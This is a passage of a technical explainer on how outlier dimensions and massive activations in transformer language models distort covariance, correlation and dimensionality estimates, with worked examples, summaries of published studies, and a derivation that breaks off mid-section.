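# How outlier dimensions and massive activations distort covariance and correlation estimates in language models

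## What do covariance and correlation measure inside a language model?

Covariance and correlation measure how two quantities vary together. Researchers who study language models apply them to activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes between receiving a text and predicting how it continues. Correlations help researchers find parts of a model that work together, and a covariance matrix lets them estimate how many independent directions the model uses. Both statistics are averages of products, so a few very large values can almost entirely determine the result, and language models produce such values. The amount of distortion depends on what the average is taken over and what the researcher subtracted first. Papers often give these details only in an appendix.

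### Tokens, dimensions and neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as reading this vector, computing an update and adding it back. The running sum is called the residual stream, and each of its $d$ coordinates is a dimension. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096.

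A layer makes two updates. Its attention block moves information between tokens by taking weighted averages over the current and earlier positions. Its feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) treats every token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to $d$ numbers. The values that come out of the nonlinear function are the neurons. For a token with normalised vector $x$, neuron $j$ has the activation

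$$a_j = \phi(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are learned weights and $\phi$ is a function such as GELU, which passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and nearly silences negative ones. So a neuron fires on tokens whose vectors point along $w_j$. Because $\phi$ acts on each neuron by itself, nobody can rotate these coordinates without changing what the block computes, and Ferrando and colleagues see in this a reason to expect individual neurons to mean something. They reserve the word "neuron" for these values. Other papers use it for dimensions of the residual stream as well.

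Before each block, the model normalises the vector. The classic operation is LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(z) = \frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta.$$

Here $\mu(z)$ and $\sigma(z)$ are the mean and standard deviation over the $d$ coordinates of one token, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift for each dimension. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square. Both methods normalise each token separately, so neither gives the dimensions a common scale across tokens. A modern transformer also normalises only the copy of the residual stream that each block reads. The residual stream keeps its size, so direct recordings of it contain every large value in full.

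### From activations to a covariance matrix

To study a layer, researchers run the model over a body of text and stack the activations into a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, one row per token and one column per dimension or neuron. They usually pool tokens from all sequences and positions, and treat the first token of a sequence like any other. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), for instance, pools the $M \cdot L$ vectors from $M$ sequences of $L$ tokens into one analysis at each layer.

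Suppose that $X$ has just four tokens and two neurons:

| Token | Neuron A | Neuron B | A minus its mean | B minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |

The covariance of columns $i$ and $j$ is the average product of their deviations from the mean:

$$\Sigma_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_{ti}-\mu_i)(x_{tj}-\mu_j).$$

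(Some authors divide by $n-1$, which makes no difference with a million tokens.) For A and B this gives $(3+3+3+3)/4 = 3$. Each neuron's covariance with itself, its variance, is 5. The covariance matrix is therefore

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 3\\ 3 & 5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Pearson correlation divides the covariance by both standard deviations, $r_{ij} = \Sigma_{ij}/\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}\Sigma_{jj}}$, and lies between −1 and 1. For A and B it is $3/5 = 0.6$.

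Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the tokens vary most. These are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the vectors $v$ with $\Sigma v = \lambda v$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along its direction. In the example, the first principal component (PC1) is the direction in which A and B rise together, with variance 8. The variance is 2 in the perpendicular direction, where one rises as the other falls. PC1 therefore accounts for 80% of the total variance, which is called the PC1 share.

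Unlike correlation, covariance depends on the scale of each column. If we multiply every value of neuron A by ten, the correlation is still 0.6 because A's standard deviation also grows tenfold. But the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are now 500 and 5, and the PC1 share rises from 80% to 99.4%. PC1 now lies almost entirely along neuron A, even though the two neurons are as closely associated as before.

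Subtracting the means also matters. Without this step, the eigenvalues in the original example become 40 and 2, and the leading direction takes 95% of the total because both neurons have a mean of 4. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language models' outputs are, centres its data before measuring dimensionality and notes that the mean direction dominates the uncentred spectrum.

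### How many directions does a model use?

The rank of $\Sigma$ is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, and on real activations it is not much use, since it counts a direction with a trace of noise in full. Researchers prefer a softer count. Del Giudice (2020) explains effective dimensionality as the number of orthogonal dimensions, all with equal variance, that would be equivalent to the structure in the data. The most common version is the participation ratio,

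$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which equals $d$ when all $d$ directions have the same variance and 1 when a single direction has all of it. For eigenvalues 8 and 2 it is $100/68 \approx 1.47$. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, cite earlier work in which the PR largest eigenvalues typically explained 70–80% of the variance.

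The main alternative comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a real-valued extension of the rank, which is the exponential of an entropy:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right).$$

The $p_i$ are shares that add up to one, but papers differ on what they are shares of. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) takes each eigenvalue as a share of their sum. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the singular values of the centred activation matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking the square root greatly reduces the leading direction's share. The participation ratio has the same ambiguity, and *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) computes it from singular values when analysing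 a regression matrix. The table applies the measures to the small example and to an invented spectrum in which one direction has as much variance as 999 others combined.

| Measure | Eigenvalues 8 and 2 | One eigenvalue of 999, and 999 eigenvalues of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 share | 80% | 50% |
| Participation ratio | 1.47 | 4.0 |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 1.65 | 63 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 1.89 | 927 |

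All the values in the right-hand column are correct and describe the same data. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so it depends mostly on the largest. Entropy gives more weight to the long tail, as the *Artificial Hivemind* study also points out.

This partly reconciles published numbers that look contradictory. Wang and colleagues found that the effective rank of the residual stream was about 90% of its full dimension, compared with about 60% for the outputs of attention blocks. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained models the size of GPT-2 small and found a participation ratio of roughly ten, out of 768, in the middle of the network, rising to seventy or more at the final layer. The studies also used different models and texts, so the difference in formulas can't account for the whole gap. In addition, Wang and colleagues dropped activation vectors whose norms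 were more than five standard deviations from the mean, because these can inflate the variance along certain directions.

Small samples bias the participation ratio downwards. Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{d} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $d$ the number of recorded neurons out of a much larger population. With a true value of 100, a hundred inputs and very many neurons, the estimate comes out near 50. Millions of tokens make this bias negligible. The derivation assumes, however, that all rows have about the same norm, which fails when some tokens carry extreme values.

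### Columns across tokens, rows across dimensions

Researchers correlate two columns of $X$ to find out whether two neurons fire on the same tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-2 models that differ only in their random initialization. It computes the Pearson correlation of every pair of neurons from different models over 100 million tokens and finds each neuron's best match. As a baseline, it repeats the search after randomly rotating each layer, which mixes the neurons together. In one model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons beat their baseline by more than 0.5. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula across model families with up to 30 billion parameters and keeps the pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match.

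One can also compare two rows, to learn whether the model represents two tokens alike. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

and here the sum runs over dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, use the fact that it is a sum to work out how much each dimension contributes to the average cosine of random token pairs. That average is a common definition of anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point the same way.

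Papers call both comparisons "correlation" or "similarity", and the formulas look alike. *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* (Zhelezniak, Savkov et al., 2019) describes both for word embeddings, the fixed word vectors that preceded transformers. Treating the words as observations gives correlations between the 300 dimensions. Transposing the matrix, so that the dimensions become the observations, gives correlations between words. The paper also shows that cosine similarity equals the Pearson correlation of two rows whenever each row has a mean of zero, which was very nearly true of the embeddings tested. *Correlations between Word Vector Sets* (Zhelezniak, Shen et al., 2019) built sentence vectors from the largest value in each dimension. This moved the means away from zero, and Pearson correlation matched human similarity ratings considerably better than cosine similarity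 did. In a transformer, LayerNorm without its learned scale and shift makes cosine similarity and Pearson correlation identical because it subtracts each row's mean. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so the two can still differ.

That is centring within a row. Subtracting column means is a different operation and can reverse a comparison between rows. In the example, tokens 1 and 4 have the raw vectors (7, 5) and (1, 3), with a cosine of 0.81. Subtracting the column means gives (3, 1) and (−3, −1), with a cosine of −1. Chun and colleagues warn that centring columns and centring rows also generally lead to different dimensionalities.

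Eliasof builds a token-by-token matrix for a single prompt, $C = \frac{1}{d}\tilde{X}\tilde{X}^{\top}$, where $\tilde{X}$ is the activation matrix minus its column means. Each entry of $C$ is a comparison of two tokens, but $C$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to a constant factor, as the ordinary covariance matrix of the dimensions, $\frac{1}{n}\tilde{X}^{\top}\tilde{X}$. The factor cancels in the PC1 share, the participation ratio and the effective rank, so anything that distorts the spectrum of one matrix distorts the spectrum of the other in the same way.

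### What the estimates are for

Researchers use covariance and correlation to group units that act together. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.24 between feed-forward neurons that respond to the same semantic role, such as who did something, and 0.10 between neurons for different roles. Researchers hope such grouping will identify small sets of neurons that do a specific job. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that together promote words starting with a vowel after "an", though it links neurons by their joint influence on predictions instead of by correlation. Researchers also use covariance and correlation to measure dimensionality, which can reveal changes that benchmarks miss. When Oskin trained models so that every layer's output could be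 read directly as a prediction, the effective dimensions in the layers before the prediction forms fell from about twenty-five to fourteen, while scores on standard tests stayed within their usual range.

The third purpose is to judge reconstructions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, ideally directions that people can interpret. Its standard score is the fraction of variance unexplained,

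$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. The denominator is the sum of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, so each direction counts in proportion to its variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the score into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. If $w_1$ is the PC1 share, then

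$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{outside}}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for a fraction $w_1 = 0.999$ of the variance. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The first figure alone would make the reconstruction look nearly perfect.

Tokens also have unequal weight, because each contributes the square of its distance from the mean. In the four-token example, tokens 1 and 4 account for 18 of neuron A's 20 units of squared deviation. Over millions of tokens, the imbalance can be far greater. A covariance matrix or a correlation may therefore mostly describe a few tokens and dimensions with extreme values, rather than ordinary tokens across thousands of dimensions.

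## What are outlier dimensions and massive activations, and why do models have them?

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream whose values are unusually large or variable on most tokens, so its column in the activation matrix $X$ has a very large spread. A massive activation is a single extreme value at a particular token and dimension, typically on the first token of the input or on a delimiter such as a full stop. It moves that token's row of $X$ far away from the others. Papers also use the terms "outlier features", "spike channels" and "rogue dimensions", and their thresholds differ so much that two researchers can list entirely different dimensions for the same model.

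### Definitions and thresholds

The earliest studies of outlier dimensions looked at BERT, a 2018 model that fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one. Every layer of BERT ends with a LayerNorm, whose learned scale and shift largely determine how big each dimension gets. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, therefore looked for outliers among these weights. They counted a dimension if both its scale and its shift were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such dimensions out of 768, numbers 308 and 381, and up to 95% of the tokens in a Wikipedia corpus had abnormally large values there. For RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, they had to lower the limit to two standard deviations. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*,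 added the requirement that removing the dimension do unusual damage (they set the factor at five) to accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

For models that predict the next token, the usual threshold for outlier dimensions comes from Dettmers and colleagues (2022), who wanted to run large models with 8-bit numbers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies it by classing a dimension as an outlier feature if its values exceed 6 in magnitude at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 sequences.

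Their own definition counts a single activation value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer's output. They call this definition loose, and the fifth-largest value they list for Llama 2 7B, 157, falls short of the second threshold at nearly 800 times the median. The absolute limit also fails in small models, which show the same pattern at lower values. For that reason, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, drop the limit and take the largest value at the token that attracts the attention.

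Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, 2025) study the last layer and use a relative threshold. They fed eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words and ranked the magnitudes of all activations in the layer. They call a dimension an outlier if its median value falls in the top 1% of that ranking.

| Definition | What it picks out | Threshold | Tokens that must be extreme |
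|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | A dimension | Scale and shift 3 standard deviations from the mean, in half of the layers | None (it uses weights) |
| Dettmers and colleagues | A dimension | Magnitude above 6, in over 25% of layers | Over 6% |
| Sun, Chen and colleagues | A single value | Magnitude above 100 and about 1,000 times the median | One |
| Macocco and colleagues | A dimension of one layer | Median in the layer's top 1% of magnitudes | At least half |

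Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether the two thresholds for next-token models select the same dimensions. By the Dettmers criterion, Llama 2 7B has 10 outlier features and Llama 2 13B has 25, but none of these dimensions carries massive activations. The definitions make this likely. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, Llama 2 7B has massive activations on at most two tokens, or 0.05%, so the dimensions that carry them could meet the 6% threshold only if ordinary tokens also had large values there. Removing the outlier features from these two models therefore leaves every massive activation in place.

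Outlier dimensions and massive activations are less clearly separated in the weights. Dimension 2100 of Llama 2 13B carries massive activations, and earlier work had identified the same dimension by its unusual normalisation weight. Removing that weight severely degrades the model.

### Where the values sit

Massive activations appear abruptly in an early layer, stay almost constant through the middle of the network and vanish near the end. Sun, Chen and colleagues ran several models on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens and found massive activations in layers 2 to 30 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. In Qwen3 8B, the seventh of 36 layers introduces the massive activations and the last two cancel them. Recordings from almost any middle layer will therefore contain them.

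| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Median | Dimensions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or newline |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token; delimiters; words such as "and" and "of" |

These figures come from Sun, Chen and colleagues, who also found values above 15,000 in Llama 2 70B. The values don't always increase with model size, since the 13B model has smaller ones than the 7B model. Timkey and van Schijndel had earlier reported values up to 3,000 in GPT-2.

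Whether a token develops massive activations depends far more on its position than on which token it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token in a model's vocabulary at the start of the input. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, and the exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data. Tokens rarely developed them at later positions. When Sun, Chen and colleagues added a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, the massive activations stayed at the same positions and dimensions in the two smaller Llama 2 models, and in Mixtral some of them moved onto the BOS token. Instruction tuning left the massive activations largely unchanged.

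By Macocco and colleagues' definition, the last layer has between 4 (opt-13b) and 38 (qwen-14b) outlier dimensions out of several thousand. In six of the eight models, it has many more than any earlier layer. Most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, and the same last layers contained no massive activations. So the distortion a researcher encounters depends largely on the layer, with a few extreme rows in the middle of the network and up to a few dozen extreme columns at its end.

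### How an early layer writes the value

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, call the layer where massive activations first appear the "massive emergence layer". In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7. Before this layer, the first token's vector is about as long as any other token's, but within it the vector's values grow several hundredfold. The normalisation before the feed-forward block contributes to this growth because the first token's values lie on dimensions with large learned scales. The feed-forward block then produces most of it.

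Recent models use a gated version of this block, in which each neuron is a product of two numbers:

$$a_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot h)\,(u_j \cdot h), \qquad y = \sum_j a_j\, w_j.$$

Here $h$ is the token's normalised vector, and $g_j$ and $u_j$ are learned weights. The vector $w_j$ is a column of the down-projection, the block's last matrix, and $y$ is the block's output. SiLU, like GELU, hardly changes large positive inputs, so if $g_j$ and $u_j$ point in nearly the same direction, the neuron's activation grows with the square of the component of $h$ along that direction.

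Sun, Canziani and colleagues found exactly this arrangement in Llama 2 7B. For an affected dimension $k$, the output is approximately

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2,$$

where the direction $s$ is nearly the same for all affected dimensions and only the factor $\lambda_k$ differs. A token whose vector lines up with $s$ therefore sets off all of these dimensions at once, in nearly fixed proportions. The four largest values in Llama 2 7B fit this pattern, since 2,622 to 1,547 and 802 to 477 are both ratios of about 1.7.

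The derivation treats SiLU as if it left its input unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute that step in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They examined six models, and SiLU came close to behaving this way only in Llama 2 7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine between SiLU's inputs and outputs on first tokens was 0.23. They show that the growth is still quadratic, because when one coordinate $x$ of the feed-forward block's input becomes large, the block's output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector that depends only on the weights.

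In Llama-3.2-1B, the coordinate is 894. In one example, its value on the first token was 8.8, while all other coordinates stayed below 2. Massive activations in this model reach about 400. Mao and colleagues tested the effect by feeding the block random vectors and swapping the largest entry into different coordinates. The block produced massive activations only when that entry was in coordinate 894.

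This mechanism also produces extreme neuron activations. A neuron's activation $a_j$ is the number that enters the down-projection, and in Llama-3.2-1B the limiting output comes almost entirely from neuron 1417. That neuron adds $a_j$ times a single weight to each dimension, so wherever the weight is below one, its activation on the first token must be larger than the spike it writes. In the other five models, the output comes from two or three neurons, which reach their extremes on the same tokens. Most published magnitudes are for the residual stream, and Sun, Chen and colleagues explicitly leave out values inside the blocks, so someone who studies neurons has to measure the inputs to the down-projection directly.

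The first token develops massive activations because it has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention block multiplies its vector by the same fixed matrix in every text. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this matrix moves nearly any starting vector towards $s$. The vectors for full stops and newlines move towards $s$ in a similar way, because several attention heads in the early layers make these tokens attend mainly to themselves.

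Residual connections then carry the value forward almost unchanged, because later blocks typically add values two to three orders of magnitude smaller in the affected dimensions. The spike persists until a late block cancels it by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign.

Each block receives a normalised copy of the residual stream. For example, a token in a model with 4,096 dimensions might have the values 2,557 and −1,507 in two of them (the averages of the two largest activations in Llama 2 7B) and 0.2 in the rest. Its root mean square would be about 46. Before the learned scales apply, RMSNorm would turn the two large values into 55 and −33, and each of the other 4,094 into 0.004. This removes nearly everything that distinguished the token from other spike tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 among spike tokens after the emergence layer,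 though the same tokens had differed before it.

Attention then concentrates on this near-constant vector. An attention head scores each available token by the dot product of a query, computed from the current token, and a key, computed from the token being scored. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Spike tokens all have nearly the same key, and in many heads the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to that key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. Spike tokens therefore become attention sinks, which receive much of the attention although they carry little content.

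Mao and colleagues tested this chain in Llama-3.2-1B by changing coordinate 894 of the first token's vector. Without the change, the first token received 89% of the attention on average in the block after the spike. Setting the coordinate to −7.5 or lower cut that to about 46% and removed the massive activations. But values of −2.5 or higher left the sink intact, including the values near zero that ordinary tokens have. Something else in the first token's vector must help sustain the sink, so the claim that a single coordinate controls the process is somewhat overstated.

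### How training produces them

The architecture makes such a chain possible, but the model must learn the necessary weights during training. McClendon and colleagues trained models of 51 to 380 million parameters and also analysed saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. They found that the dimensions carrying the spike depend on the random seed. Three versions of Pythia-410m with different seeds have no dimension in common among their top three. The dimensions are settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000, and the spike later becomes more concentrated in them. Between step 16,000 and the end of training, the top three dimensions' share of the sink token's squared length rises from 55% to 99%.

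Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, strongly affects how large the values become. In the 51-million-parameter model, the peak magnitude was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is here the decay coefficient, so four times the decay halves the peak. With no decay, the values never peaked during the run. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw the same tendency when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model in the style of Llama. Switching off weight decay raised its largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, got slightly worse, from 10.1 to 10.4.

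Weight decay limits the values but doesn't create them. Their growth seems to depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Nearly all large models use AdamW or a relative, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a tiny but steady gradient can produce a full-sized update. In Pythia, McClendon and colleagues found that the raw gradients sustaining the large dimensions were about a hundred times too weak to offset weight decay, while the rescaled ones were strong enough. Elhage and colleagues (2023) had already argued that this rescaling is why extreme values line up with single coordinates, since little else in the architecture favours one coordinate over another.

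Large values in the sink token may also help during training. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) point out that a token collects gradients from all the tokens that attend to it, and that normalisation divides those gradients by the token's root mean square. A large value would therefore limit the updates. When McClendon and colleagues silenced individual large dimensions in their small model, the gradient changed almost exactly as this explanation predicts. The effect depended on the size of the whole vector rather than on the largest dimension in particular, which would explain why the dimensions are interchangeable between seeds. It is still unknown why some large dimensions survive to the end of training and others collapse.

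### Artefact or function?

A trained model depends heavily on its massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in the layer where they first appear and let the computation continue. In Llama 2 7B, zeroing four activations sent perplexity to infinity and cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69.0% to 36.8%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. When they instead replaced the massive activations with their averages over 100 sequences, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.9%.

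The replacement test matters more for statistics because it shows that the model uses massive activations as constants, much like the bias term in a linear equation, and that they carry almost no information about the text. The largest one in Llama 2 7B averages 2,557 across sequences, with a standard deviation of only 141. Nearly all the variance it adds to a pooled sample therefore comes from the difference in value between spike tokens and ordinary ones.

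Zeroing outlier values in a trained model cannot show that the model had to develop them. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled 48 weights belonging to BERT's two outlier dimensions, its loss on masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling weights in randomly chosen dimensions raised it only to 2.31. In models already fine-tuned on a task, disabling the outlier weights lowered scores by up to 44 points. When the researchers disabled the weights before fine-tuning instead, the models recovered and scored within three points of the original on every task.

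Outlier dimensions in the last layer have a more specific use, at least in some models. Macocco and colleagues set them to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the right next token:

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
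| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

The proposed explanation is token frequency. When only its 36 outlier dimensions are kept, pythia-12b predicts "the" for nearly a third of the passages and uses only 195 different tokens. In the intact model, these 36 dimensions add about as much to the scores of such common tokens as the other 5,084 combined. They do so in nearly every context, so the other dimensions have to outweigh them when a rarer word fits. In opt-13b and gemma-9b, the outlier dimensions' contributions nearly cancel out, which is consistent with the negligible damage in those models. The same threshold therefore selects dimensions that have an important function in one model but no known function in another.

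In older work on BERT, Puccetti and colleagues also found that the size of a token's values in the outlier dimensions correlates with the token's frequency in the training data, most strongly in particular layers. Yet removing the outliers made BERT predict frequent words more often, whereas it makes most of the newer models predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the criteria for outliers may explain the difference. An outlier dimension that does track word frequency, unlike a constant spike on the first token, has variance that is partly real signal, so deleting the dimension removes useful information along with noise.

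Removing BERT's outlier dimensions also stopped attention heads that had focused on special tokens and punctuation from doing so. This links these dimensions to attention sinks too, even though they are large on nearly all tokens. The clear division between outlier dimensions and massive activations in Llama 2 may therefore not hold for every architecture.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested the artefact view by changing the architecture. Spikes might arise because the residual stream has to hold both intermediate results and the final answer, so Vemula split it into two streams. Layers may overwrite the working stream but can only add to the protected stream, which the model uses to make its prediction. If the double role caused the spikes, the protected stream should stay free of outliers.

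In a model with 290 million parameters, the protected stream developed an outlier in the same dimension as the working stream. The protected stream's average magnitude in that dimension was 3.4 times as high on the first token as over all tokens. A penalty that discouraged writing to the protected stream increased this ratio to 4.7. Vemula concludes that the outlier values serve a function and reappear wherever the model reads out its answer.

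The experiment is good evidence against the double-role explanation, but much weaker evidence that language models cannot do without the large values. The rebuilt outlier was small, with an average magnitude in its dimension 7 times that of the median dimension, compared with 28 times in the standard model. The standard model's top outlier was also no larger on the first token than elsewhere (a ratio of 1.01), so by the usual definitions it was an outlier dimension and not a massive activation. A third model, which normalised its queries and keys, had neither the concentration on the first token nor a large outlier, although its perplexity was about the same.

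Together, the interventions suggest that models need some way for a head to attend to nothing in particular, and that huge activations are a common way to do this but can be replaced by other designs. Even in existing models, these activations can be stronger than is useful. When Shi and colleagues masked some of the dimensions that keep the spike token's input to attention rigid, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B improved slightly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 53.8% to 54.3% without further training.

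### Which changes reduce them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues again provide the most systematic comparison. They trained variants of their 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The last column gives the share of heads in which one token receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

| Variant | Perplexity | Largest activation | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
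| Standard (normalisation before each block) | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| Extra normalisation after each block; input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0% |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |
| A gate on each attention head, computed from the current token | 10.1 | 186 | 6.4% |
| Loss computed only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 38,470 | 13.0% |

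The standard pre-norm design normalises each block's input but does not limit the size of its output. Normalising the output as well removes most of the spike without worsening perplexity. DynamicTanh, a bounded function applied to each coordinate separately, has a similar effect because it cannot turn a large value into a near-constant vector. The sinks remain in these variants, so a sink does not require a massive activation. Massive activations do not require sinks either. When training excluded early positions from the loss, sinks became much rarer while the largest activation grew tenfold.

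Gating removes both. It multiplies each head's output by a number that depends on the current token, so the model can switch a head off directly and has less need for a token that absorbs attention. A gate with a fixed value is much less effective, leaving the largest activation at about 1,900.

The type of feed-forward block matters less than one might expect from the mechanism. A model with an ungated GELU block had a largest activation of 3,369. Models with only linear feed-forward blocks, or with attention alone, still exceeded 600 by building the value up over several layers. Moderate differences between variants deserve little weight, since training the standard model on twice as much data lowered its largest activation from 3,818 to 1,848.

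Another approach gives each attention head a learned key and value that belong to no token. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 this way. It developed no massive activations and reached the same loss as the standard version, but its largest activations still rose gradually with depth. Simpler variants, such as a key and value fixed at zero, did not prevent massive activations.

Changing the optimiser may address the cause of the outliers. McClendon and colleagues report that Park and colleagues (2025) replaced Adam with an optimiser that favours no particular coordinates and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. This run is much longer than any in the table, so it is the best sign that outliers are avoidable with a realistic amount of training data.

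These remedies all apply before or during training, so they don't help researchers who analyse open models that are already trained. Massive activations appear in recent open models such as Qwen3 and Ministral 3, as well as in Llama 2.

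## How can a few tokens change the correlation between two neurons?

A sample of activations from a trained model is likely to include a few tokens with extreme values. Dravid and colleagues write the Pearson correlation between two neurons as an average of products, one for each token. To get a token's product, they measure how many standard deviations each neuron's activation lies from its mean and multiply the two numbers. For most tokens, the product is roughly between −1 and 1. A token on which both activations lie 30 standard deviations above their means contributes 900, so one such token in a thousand adds 0.9 to the average.

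### A model with two groups of tokens

Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tokens is extreme and the rest are ordinary. On ordinary tokens, neurons $i$ and $j$ have means $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, variances $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{ij}$. On extreme tokens, they have the same variances and covariance, but their means are $\mu_i + a_i$ and $\mu_j + a_j$, where the shifts $a_i$ and $a_j$ can be positive, negative or zero.

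Neuron $i$ then has the overall mean $\mu_i + \varepsilon a_i$. The mean of the ordinary tokens lies $\varepsilon a_i$ below this value, and the mean of the extreme tokens lies $(1-\varepsilon)a_i$ above it. The covariance of the pooled sample is the covariance within the groups plus the weighted average product of these gaps:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{ij} = \sigma_{ij} + (1-\varepsilon)(\varepsilon a_i)(\varepsilon a_j) + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2 a_i a_j = \sigma_{ij} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,a_i a_j.$$

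Setting $j = i$ gives the variance, $\mathrm{Var}_i = \sigma_i^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)a_i^2$. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances.

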